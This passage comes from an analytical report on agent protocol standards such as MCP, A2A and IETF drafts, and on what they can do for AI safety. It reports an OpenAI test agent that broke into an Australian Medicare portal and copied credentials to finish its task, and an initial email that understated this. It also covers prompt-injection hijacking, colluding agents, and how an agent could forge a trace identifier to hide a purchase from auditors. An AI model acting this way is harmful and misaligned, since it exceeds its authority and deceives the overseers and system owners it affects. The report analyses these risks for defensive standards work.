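It is weaker evidence that somebody could add a safety provision just as late. Thaler's first principle is that a transition is easiest when the people who bear the costs also get the benefits. A company that rewrote its MCP server got simpler and cheaper operation in return, but a company that adds revocation may mostly be protecting other people. A new specification also doesn't switch off the old servers. Thaler warns that when two versions coexist, an attacker can choose the weaker one, or force its use by claiming not to understand the stronger one. An agent could avoid revocation by claiming to support only the version without it.

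The July release also made another breaking change less likely. Before it, MCP had no formal policy on removing features, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Now at least twelve months must pass between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. The maintainers expect developers to be able to move software from the July version to later ones without rewriting its basic connection code. How easily the protocol changed in its first twenty months is therefore probably a poor guide to the next twenty.

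New capabilities can now start as optional extensions, which have their own maintainers and version numbers. This makes it easier for safety researchers to contribute, but companies can decline to support an extension. Leaving out a feature that displays forms or charts matters little, whereas revocation fails if one company in the chain leaves it out.

### Rival protocols and the web

Rivals to MCP and A2A are still appearing, including the proposal to take agent traffic off HTTP. In Arthur's model, this could be the early period before one technology gets far enough ahead to become locked in. But several protocols could also survive, because MCP and A2A do different jobs and a company can support more than one protocol at once, whereas a typist usually learned one keyboard. In that case, the revocation rule would be less likely to reach wide use through any one specification.

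MCP's strongest competitor may be the ordinary website. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026) doubts that MCP will ever offer as many connection points as there are websites. Browsers already isolate untrusted code, handle sign-in and let a person step in. Every major AI platform now provides a browser or a way to use one, although a year earlier the common expectation was that agents would bypass the browser. Le Hegaret works for the W3C, whose standards would gain if agents used the web this way, but the reasoning fits Arthur's model well because the web has had more than three decades to build up its lead.

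If Le Hegaret is right, lock-in favours the web's existing rules for identity and trust, and a provision that exists only in MCP will miss much of what agents do. But some of the web's rules for agents may still be undecided. Le Hegaret cites HUMAN Security figures for June 2026 showing that 79% of agent visits were to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkout and payment pages, so few businesses can yet depend on a particular way for an agent to show that it is authorised to spend someone's money.

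### Which choices last longest

How long a protocol choice lasts seems to depend mainly on how many independent organisations would have to change together, and on whether each would gain from changing.

On that test, identifiers should last longest. Organisations copy them into logs, access lists and contracts, and a new format is little use until both ends support it. IPv4 addresses have survived for this reason, despite a long-predicted shortage. An agent's identifier, or the number identifying a particular grant of authority, could be similarly durable.

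Credential formats are almost as hard to change, since the issuer, the agent and every company that checks the credential must read it the same way. Thaler observes that software can often convert one syntax to another, but almost never one meaning to another. For example, if "may act for this person" includes the right to pass authority on in one format but not in another, software cannot determine whether the person meant to grant that right.

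Trust defaults, meaning what software accepts without further checks, are easier to loosen than to tighten. Loosening a strict default rarely breaks existing software, but tightening a permissive one breaks whatever has come to rely on it. When the HTTP/2 group banned a feature called renegotiation, it caused trouble for sites that used it to authenticate users. The group also considered banning unencrypted connections, but decided that the risk to adoption was too great. The difficulty of tightening defaults later favors starting strict, although a strict default can put off early adopters.

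Making a provision mandatory matters most in a protocol's first version, because every compliant program will then have it. A requirement added later reaches only the programs that somebody updates. Designers can ease the change by phasing it in, as MCP's maintainers are doing with one sign-in check. Applications must now verify a field when it is present, and a future version will require them to reject responses that omit it.

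Session handling, message routing and error codes are much easier to change. Shared libraries hide most of these details from the rest of a company's software, and few outside records depend on them. The July release replaced an MCP-specific error code with a standard one, and the change took up two sentences of the announcement.

In the earlier formula, L might be under two years for a rule about sessions and more than twenty for an identifier. The extra years count only if T is long, so a researcher who expects the decisive years to come soon should not spend much extra effort on permanence.

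In the revocation rule, the identifier that links each token to the traveller's original approval is harder to add later than the message that tells the hotel's agent to stop. Developers can redesign the message in any later release, but it has to identify the authority it cancels. If every token already carries the identifier, developers can add or improve cancellation years later. Without it, the payment agent cannot tell which of its tokens to drop, and every company that issues tokens would first have to change its format. A researcher with time to argue for only one of the two should argue for the identifier.

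## Which AI risks a protocol can reduce

Suppose the researcher wins that argument, and the specification now requires every token to carry an identifier for the traveller's original approval. The requirement makes nobody safer until programmers build the feature, companies switch it on, and somebody reads the identifiers and acts on what they find. Some harms also never pass through a protocol, so no protocol rule can stop them.

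### From a sentence in a specification to a harm averted

Somebody has to write the provision first, and a working group's charter may leave it out. In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz, who want the IETF to standardise audit records for agents, proposed a charter for a group that would define record formats but no "auditing policies or compliance frameworks". Even if the group finished all its planned work, somebody else would have to decide which companies must keep records.

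A protocol can include a safeguard without requiring it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* proposes the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) for recording how people and agents share work. Every CHAP system must log its messages, but signatures, verified identities and a log that reveals later edits are optional. This keeps the mandatory part small enough to test in full. However, a company could comply with CHAP and keep a log that its own staff can rewrite without detection.

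Then programmers have to build the feature. In a show of hands at a July 2026 IETF session on agent communication, 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, according to the session's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

Companies also leave finished features switched off. This matters most for revocation, which works only if every company in the chain has switched it on. If four in five companies do, and a task passes through three companies picked at random, all three will have it on only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

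Someone must also check what the feature reports, because a certificate that nobody verifies can mislead people more than no certificate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often did no checking, and research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

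The last step is to act on the result. When Chan and colleagues wrote, several civil society groups were collecting reports of AI incidents, but no government or company was committed to responding to them.

If each of these six steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the provision would work about 26% of the time. The formula for V already includes the first two steps in p1 and much of the third in a, so an estimate of r should cover only the last three to avoid double counting.

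### What an audit trail would record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes records that connect the agents involved in a task. The draft is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without records connecting the three agents, the user cannot tell which one went wrong.

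Under the proposal, each party records its own part of the task:

| What happens | Record | Who makes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a cheap flight | Interaction | The user's software | The request, and any later approvals or refusals |
| The user allows the agent to buy a ticket | Authorization transition | Any party to the change | The permissions before and after, what triggered the change and who was responsible |
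| The user's agent hands the task to the agency's agent | Delegation | The user's agent | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when |
| The agency's agent asks for a seat | Action | The agency's agent | The operation, its target and the authority the agent held |
| The airline issues the ticket | Service | The airline | The request as it reached the airline |

All the records carry the same trace identifier, and each can point to the event that led to it.

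The weakest evidence for a record is a signature from whoever made it. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents may still be false. For stronger evidence, a separate service can check the machine and confirm which software was running, and in which configuration, when the agent acted. A transparency log, a register to which entries can only be added, can issue a receipt proving that the record existed in that form at a given time. Kühlewind and Birkholz let each deployment choose the machine check, the log, both or neither. But they insist that nobody should have to trust the agent, so they want an independent service to handle the records and the airline's own record to corroborate the agents' accounts.

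An investigator would gather every record with the same trace identifier, put them in order, and replay the permission changes to see what each agent was allowed to do when the purchase went through. The agency is at fault if the user's agent passed on the request for a cheap fare and the agency's agent asked for business class, while the airline is at fault if it received a request for economy and issued business class.

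The investigator might need more than the delegation record for this. In the draft's example, that record contains a permission to send email and an expiry time. A similar record for booking flights would probably show that the agent could book them, but not that the user wanted a cheap one. The price limit would be in the recorded conversation between the agents, which is also the part most likely to contain private information.

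Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that the design does not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, operators who collude across all the roles, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. The records are for use afterwards, and stopping an agent mid-task is out of scope. If an agent overpays for a ticket, the user gets evidence to support a refund claim, but the design does not stop the purchase.

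Speakers at the July session raised two further problems. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that an agent's runtime credentials expire, but an investigator needs to know long afterwards who was responsible for the agent. Pamela Dingle warned that ending a session is much harder than starting one, especially when the agent is no longer available to receive the message ending it.

### Controls outside the agent

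Audit records are one example of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with everything else. They compare it to traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which make roads safer by changing the conditions in which everyone drives. Most research on agent safety is more like driver training, because it changes the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues consider that research useful but insufficient, because agents of many kinds will interact with each other and with institutions.

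"Infrastructure for AI Agents" describes three functions of such infrastructure. The first is attribution, which ties actions to an agent or its user through identifiers, certificates and links to a legal identity. The second is shaping interactions, for instance by giving agents their own channel into a service or letting a person reject an action before it takes effect. The third is response, which includes incident reports and ways to undo what an agent did.

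The best safety argument for agent protocols is that an agent can do less damage if others limit their dealings with it. If a worm, a piece of malicious text, is spreading from one agent to another, and agents reach a payment service through a separate channel, the service can close that channel while people continue to pay. It can do this without knowing why the agents are misbehaving. But this works only if agents use the channel. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might soon manage with interfaces built for people. Agents now work through browsers, so the chance to move them to a separate channel may already be mostly gone.

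Chan and colleagues take no position on which infrastructure to build first, but they point out that tools for approving or undoing actions are useful even if few companies adopt them, whereas an identifier is useless until others recognise it. This is a problem for standards work because the controls with the most immediate benefit have the least need for a common standard, while those that need one help only after it is widely adopted.

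### Gradual loss of human influence

Chan and colleagues leave out diffuse effects such as mass unemployment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) address such effects in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has more reason to keep them represented than one that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits.

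As AI takes over the work, companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that drop it. Losses in one area then worsen losses in others, because companies can use economic power to influence policy, and policy can bring them more economic power. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or conspiring. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future, that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

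None of the paper's six core claims is about protocols, so an advocate of standards work has to add a further step. The advocate might argue that people hand over influence through many small delegations, so the rules of delegation affect how much influence they keep. A protocol could require that authority expire, that it be traceable to a responsible person, or that large commitments get fresh approval. The advocate could add that if every company had to follow the same rule, none would lose business to a rival by keeping people involved.

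The added step is weak because a protocol can require someone to press "approve" but cannot make them think about what they are approving. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Each delegation in their scenario could also be lawful, properly recorded and exactly what the company wanted. If a company replaced its purchasing department with agents, the staff would lose their influence even with a perfect audit trail.

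Audit records might at least help measure disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues want better estimates of how far it has gone, and the records could show, for example, what share of a company's payments a person approved.

### Valid credentials and the wrong goal

An agent can identify itself correctly, hold valid authority and still do harm. Its training may have given it the wrong goal, or an attacker may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page. Le Hegaret observes that an attacker can now hijack an agent with ordinary text, and that the attack's success depends on the agent's authority and how it handles untrusted content.

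A protocol can limit the agent's authority. If the traveller's token permits one airline purchase of up to $2,000, a hijacked agent can waste that much but cannot empty the bank account. How the agent treats untrusted text depends on the model and the software around it, so that problem belongs to alignment and security research.

The charter under discussion at the July session went further and put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls, but did not expect the group to solve deepfakes. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected OAuth to supply the rules about what an agent may do instead. In the show of hands, 124 people judged the initial scope incorrect and 38 judged it correct, but several speakers wanted the group to do less, so this was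 not a vote for Bisht's position. Bisht's request is still reasonable, because a protocol can deliver evidence to software that tries to judge behaviour, even though the protocol cannot judge it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

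OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

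*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates from government documents. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

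An identity rule might have shown Services Australia whose agent had broken into its portal, if the agent had signed its requests and the portal had kept the signatures. But staff would have had to notice the intrusion first. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect it. A signature would not have fixed the flaw, because the server would run instructions that anyone sent through its public page, without an account or password. The portal could have rejected unsigned programs, but an agent that exploits a flaw can also pose as an ordinary browser. On another Australian site, OpenAI's agents went through third-party browsing services, so a signature might have identified only the intermediary.

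*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without requiring all of them to register beforehand. It uses "canaries", distinctive pieces of text that an agent reads and its vendor can later recognise. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, simple canaries worked almost perfectly. They would have helped in this case only if someone had noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had agreed to search for them.

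A revocation rule would have had no effect, because Services Australia had never given the agent any authority to revoke. Better credentials might have helped in a related incident, where OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each agent's credential to be short-lived and tied to a secret that the agent keeps, so that nobody can use a copy without the secret. Such a credential could have blocked the query, although OpenAI considers it unclear whether the agency meant the data to be open.

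A common format for audit records would not have exposed the breach sooner, because OpenAI already had enough records to reconstruct it and nobody had looked at them in time. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia could have checked the first account itself if it had kept its own records where the agent could not alter them. An agreed channel for urgent reports might also have shortened the five days between the email and confirmation, but 83 days had already passed.

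Repairing the server and limiting the model more tightly could have prevented the breach. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut such research environments off from the live internet, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff. One breach during training is weak evidence about how much revocation could help with a travel booking. But the breach is close to what many safety researchers fear, a model that breaks through a barrier to finish its task, and agent protocols would have made little difference to it.

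### How better protocols could do harm

Chan and colleagues expect people to be more willing to deal with agents that are linked to their users. They compare this to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's main protocol, which made large-scale online shopping possible. They regard faster adoption as a benefit, but someone who thinks companies are deploying agents too quickly could see it as a harm. If a standard cut the harm per task by 20% but led people to give agents 50% more tasks, total harm would rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

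The strength of this objection depends on the provision. A simpler way to find and connect to services probably speeds up deployment more than a duty to accept cancellations. Companies are also deploying agents without waiting for safety provisions. Le Hegaret cites Cloudflare figures showing that AI agents made more than 18 times as many requests a day in September 2026 as a year earlier. Chan and colleagues note that barriers to adoption may not stop determined criminals, so poor standards could hold back careful users most. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid work that mainly makes connection easier, but a weaker reason to avoid work on revocation.

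Privacy is a harder problem because the feature that makes an agent traceable can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal all of this, whereas a record of visits to airline websites would reveal little. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. She also points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

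Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their trace identifiers create this risk. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, encrypting the chain so that only an auditor can read it, or replacing it with a meaningless code when a task leaves a company. Records can also carry a digital fingerprint of a conversation instead of the text, but an entry in a transparency log still shows that an interaction took place and when. These protections also make investigations harder. If every service sees a different identifier, someone has to keep the key that connects them, and that party becomes a target for thieves and governments.

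Identifiers are among the hardest design choices to change, so one that exposes users could last for decades. For an identifier, r could easily be negative, and a reviewer who prevents a bad design may do more good than one who adds a new feature.

### Which risks fall where

A protocol helps most when the harm has to pass through it and the other side has a chance to refuse.

| How far a protocol helps | Risks | Reason |
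|---|---|---|
| Well | An impostor poses as a company's agent; an agent holds more authority than it needs; a token still works after the task is over; companies dispute who approved a purchase | The other side can check the request, refuse it or keep evidence of it |
| Partly | Hidden instructions hijack an agent; malicious text spreads between agents; agents from different companies collude | Rules can limit the damage and preserve the messages, but cannot reliably reveal what the messages are for |
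| Hardly at all | An agent exploits a flaw in a server; an agent pursues the wrong goal within its authority; a model helps someone build a weapon; people gradually lose influence | The harm bypasses the protocol or breaks none of its rules |

The value of r therefore depends on which harms a person wants to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good protocols would remove half of the harm in the first row, a tenth in the second and a hundredth in the third. If 100 units of harm a year were divided 50, 30 and 20 among the rows, protocols would prevent about 28 units. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might divide them 5, 15 and 80, and protocols would then prevent about 5.

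Companies already pay specialists to reduce the risks in the first row, so a safety researcher is more likely to add something by working on the risks in the second. For example, the researcher could argue for tighter default limits on what a hijacked agent can spend, or for records that help monitoring software spot agents working together.

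## Who is writing agent standards now

A researcher who took up either of those tasks would join groups made up mostly of engineers from large technology companies. One argument for joining is that hardly anyone from AI safety takes part, so one more person would change a lot. The published participant lists give some support to the premise, but much less to the conclusion.

### The IETF sessions

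Eight people presented at the IETF's July 2026 session on agent communication. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Six of the eight came from makers of network equipment, which may help explain why the proposal was mostly about keeping a connection going between agents. Alibaba was the only one of the five companies that makes leading AI models.

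About 40 other people spoke or wrote in the chat, and the IETF minutes give an employer for only one of them, another Alibaba engineer. Email addresses fill a few of the gaps. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for the session, lists nine proponents, six with company addresses and three with personal ones. The minutes list two of those three as Cisco employees, but neither document gives an employer for the third, Jonathan Rosenberg. The affiliations in the minutes are provisional, because Orie Steele, who co-chaired the session, compiled the draft with an AI agent from notes, slides and the chat log, and left it to participants to correct.

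Neither document mentions an AI safety organisation, but so many employers are unknown that a safety researcher could easily have been in the discussion without being identified as one.

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for IT security, wrote the auditing draft. They and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session on the subject, according to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

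### The bodies behind MCP and A2A

Companies hold nearly all the formal positions around the two main protocols.

| Body | What it controls | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A steering committee (March 2026) | A2A's technical direction | Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP, IBM |
| MCP lead and core maintainers | MCP's text | Eight individuals, including employees of Amazon Web Services and OpenAI |
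| AAIF governing board | Budgets, members and new projects | Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg, Shopify |
| Chairs and co-chairs of AAIF's seven working groups (May 2026) | Discussion of identity, security, traceability and other shared problems | Two each from Cisco, IBM and Diagrid; one each from Shopify, OpenAI, JPMorgan Chase, SAP, Datadog, Runlayer, Google and Workato |

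The board and the chairs come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* and Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* pages.

According to Agent2Agent's governance page, A2A's committee seats belong to the companies, each of which can replace its representative. The page omits the employer of one member, Todd Segal, but *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists it as Google. This committee arrangement was meant for the project's startup phase. A permanent one was due 18 months after the project began, or late December 2026 counting from the June 2025 launch at the Linux Foundation, unless the committee chose another date.

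MCP's seats, by contrast, belong to individuals, who keep them when they change jobs and have no term limit, according to Model Context Protocol's governance page. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, appoint the core maintainers and can veto any decision. The page doesn't list the maintainers' employers, but Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services had become a core maintainer. Nick Cooper, another core maintainer, also represents OpenAI on AAIF's board.

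So an independent safety researcher could in principle earn a place among MCP's maintainers. They could also contribute to A2A, and its committee could vote to make them a maintainer, but under the startup rules only employees of the eight companies could join the committee.

AAIF's wider membership is more varied. AAIF had 305 member organisations in October 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and NIST among the latest to join. Consumer Reports, several universities and two US national laboratories had joined by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). None of these organisations has a board seat.

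### The replies to NIST

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of AI agents by 9 March. Anyone could reply without joining an organization, so the replies should show who cares enough about the subject to write a few pages.

Counts of the responses to NIST's request for information (RFI) on securing AI agent systems differ. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports over 80 substantive comments. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, counted more than 500 submissions and said they came from large companies, defence contractors, startups and cybersecurity firms. The difference may be due to what each counted as substantive.

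Anthropic (2026) replied, as did the technology trade association CCIA (2026) and two industry coalitions on cybersecurity and identity. Companies had a practical reason to take part. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that they might be able to shape standards by engaging early, before the standards affected purchasing rules and supervision.

Some replies came from outside industry, and a few raised concerns that safety researchers share. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a technical design for overseeing agents while they run, intervening, and reporting incidents. *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, argued that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. Two academic computing bodies,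 the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association, asked for research on failures that spread from one agent to another.

Affiliations can be misleading. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues wrote the official summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. One of those colleagues is Peter Cihon, whose 2019 report urged people with relevant expertise to join AI standards work. Anyone who sorted the summary's authors by employer would count Cihon as a government official and conclude that no one from AI safety was involved.

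Standards representatives from companies that do safety research don't necessarily work on safety themselves. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, but its representative on AAIF's board is an intellectual property lawyer. We can't tell from a person's employer what they are trying to achieve, or how much freedom the employer gives them to pursue it.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the best recent count of the field, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into full-time jobs), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese listed the known organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each one.

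The total is probably too low. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, and readers thought some of these figures were small. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all risen since his 2022 count. The reader suggested that if he keeps finding people he had missed, the current figure might need to rise by 50 to 100%, to between 1,650 and 2,200. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from using a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size.

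A broader definition gives a larger number. 80,000 Hours has estimated that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, including those at AI companies and universities, according to the EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at AI conferences and found 1,282 on AI safety in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. Most such papers have several authors, so many more than 600 people probably do some technical safety research.

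The field has also grown since McAleese counted it. He estimated annual growth of 21% on the technical side and about 30% on the non-technical side. At those rates, the 1,100 he counted in September 2025 would have grown to almost 1,400 by September 2026.

Very few of these people seem to work on standards of any kind, perhaps partly because of the research they do. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely on benchmarks and the internals of models, and rarely on audits or deployed systems, so most safety researchers rarely need to read a protocol specification.

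### Safety organisations that work on standards

Three groups are known for standards work, and all three concentrate on risk management.

SaferAI, based in Paris, is the largest. McAleese put its whole staff at 14. It has advertised on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* for a standards researcher to write and revise documents for ISO/IEC, NIST and the European standards bodies, with two to six trips a year to meetings. The advertisement lists AI risk management and language model evaluation as topics and does not mention agent protocols.

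McAleese counted two people at AI Standards Lab, which drafts risk-management material for the standards that will support the EU's AI Act. Tony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a guide to applying NIST's risk management framework to general-purpose AI models. The guide covers how a developer can identify and reduce risks, but not what one company's agent should send to another's.

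Even if everyone at SaferAI and AI Standards Lab worked on standards full time, they would make up about 1.5% of McAleese's total. The share working on agent protocols is presumably smaller. Safety researchers write about agent protocols, as Chan and colleagues did in "Infrastructure for AI Agents", but someone else still has to write the controls they recommend into a specification.

AAIF's membership fits this pattern. It announced about 100 new members in total in May and October 2026. The only one connected to an organisation on McAleese's list is NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation had ten staff by his count. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are also on his list, were already members.

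These groups have gone where regulation gives standards the most force. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. *Bias Baked In* (2025), from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies. Industry's share is larger at AAIF, where companies hold all eight board seats and lead all the working groups, with 14 positions between them. The comparison is rough, because the JTC 21 figure covers ordinary members and the AAIF figures cover only leaders.

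### What their absence proves

People outside safety organisations already want the revocation rule and could write it themselves, so the work may be less neglected than it seems.

At the July session, the presenters from Cisco and Alibaba used an example much like the Lisbon trip. A business traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the cancellation has to reach every company involved. They argued that existing web connections handle this badly. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that the proposed charter already listed independent revocation as a reason for the work. The request for the session also described access tokens limited to the operations the user has allowed.

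Identity specialists elsewhere are working on the same problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation has a working group on trusted agents. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups* quotes the foundation's director, Kim Hamilton Duffy, as saying that such agents need "adaptive, revocable delegation spanning organizational boundaries". The OpenID Foundation's group on AI and identity and AAIF's group on identity and trust work on similar questions.

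The group also seems to have plenty of volunteers. In July, 137 people said they would write or review drafts. They only had to click a button to say so, and many will never do it, but if one in ten did, the group would have about 14 reviewers, nearly as many people as SaferAI and AI Standards Lab employ together.

All this affects p0, the chance of inclusion without the added person, which the worked example put at 0.20. With so much interest from engineers, 0.20 looks low for a basic way to cancel an agent's authority, since several people might already have asked for one before a safety researcher does.

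The better argument for taking part is that safety researchers may notice gaps that engineers miss. This argument depends on the engineers' threat models, their assumptions about who might cause harm and how. An engineer who works on identity systems plans for thieves, impostors and faulty software, but may not plan for an agent that works against its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

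This is wrong as a general claim about agent standards. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrusted, and their design includes a way to record that an agent should have asked a person for approval and did not. NIST went further in its request and asked about models that pursue misaligned objectives or exploit loopholes in their instructions even though nobody has tampered with them.

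The July proposal fits the criticism better. Its presenters discussed agents that crash, get stuck in loops or mix up two tasks, but the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour. Many of the proposed controls would help anyway, because a spending limit works equally well whether the agent is hijacked, faulty or disobedient.

An agent's aims matter more when it tries to get around a control. Kühlewind and Birkholz discuss operators who collude, for example, but not agents that collude without their operators' knowledge. Their proposal would also let records include a model's written reasoning when it is available. Safety researchers have found that such reasoning can omit what actually drove a decision, so they could advise auditors on how much weight to give it.

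The draft has a more specific gap in how it links records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest carrying the trace identifier from one company to the next either inside the access token or in a header, a line of information attached to a web request. The company that issues a token normally signs it, so an agent cannot change the identifier inside without making the token invalid. But an agent can write anything in a header. To hide the business-class ticket, it could attach a new identifier to the purchase, and an investigator who searched for the original one would not find the airline's record.

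The draft tells agents to pass this information on unchanged, but this only works if the agent obeys. A reviewer could ask that services take the identifier from the signed token whenever there is one. Kühlewind and Birkholz say a detailed threat analysis is still to come, so they may well close the gap themselves. Meanwhile, someone used to thinking about deceptive agents could spot this sort of problem in an afternoon and report it in a single email to the mailing list.

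## Whether standards bodies move fast enough

The email would take an afternoon, but the correction protects nobody until companies run software that includes it. The auditing draft is still an individual proposal and has yet to go through most of the IETF's process. This wait is d in the earlier formula, the delay before a provision takes effect, and it matters most to people who expect AI to advance quickly.

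### From draft to published standard

A draft submitted to the IETF expires after six months unless its authors update it. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes control of the text. Once the group reaches rough consensus, the draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of area directors who each oversee part of the IETF's work. The whole IETF gets a last chance to comment, the area directors raise any objections of their own, and an editor prepares the text for publication as an RFC, a document in the IETF's permanent series.

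*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020. This figure covers only drafts that became RFCs, so it does not measure how many were abandoned.

At the W3C, an idea often starts in a community group, whose reports are not standards. A working group then publishes a Working Draft, followed by a Candidate Recommendation, when the W3C looks for evidence that developers can implement the text. After member organisations review it, it becomes a Recommendation. WebAuthn, which lets people sign in with a fingerprint or a security key instead of a password, took 33 months to go from its first public draft in May 2016 to Recommendation in March 2019.

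ISO's process has more formal voting. National standards organisations vote on whether to start a project, experts draft the text, and the committee comments on it. The national organisations then have twelve weeks to vote on the draft standard and, if it needs another round, eight more to vote on the final version. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

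### Agent proposals at the IETF in 2026

The IETF meets three times a year, in March, July and November, so a proposal that misses one meeting usually waits four months for the next.

By early 2026 there had been so many side meetings about agents that people could not follow them all. In *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, Farrel (2026) requested a two-hour session to bring the efforts together and expected 200 people. The session took place in Shenzhen on 18 March, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). The organisers ruled out choosing between competing proposals or forming a working group. They planned to give about six efforts ten minutes each for short summaries, without deep discussion.

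One of those efforts became agentproto, the proposal for agent communication. Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Protocols* two earlier side meetings, in Madrid and Montreal, and expected to be ready to ask for a working group in July. The Madrid meeting was in July 2025, about ten months before they made the formal request.

Krishnan submitted that request on 17 May, and the IETF approved it on 11 June. IETF attendance records list 368 people at the session in Vienna on 23 July. They voted 154 to 51 to form a working group with the proposed charter, but rejected the charter's scope 124 to 38. If the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them voted to form the group under a charter whose scope they rejected.

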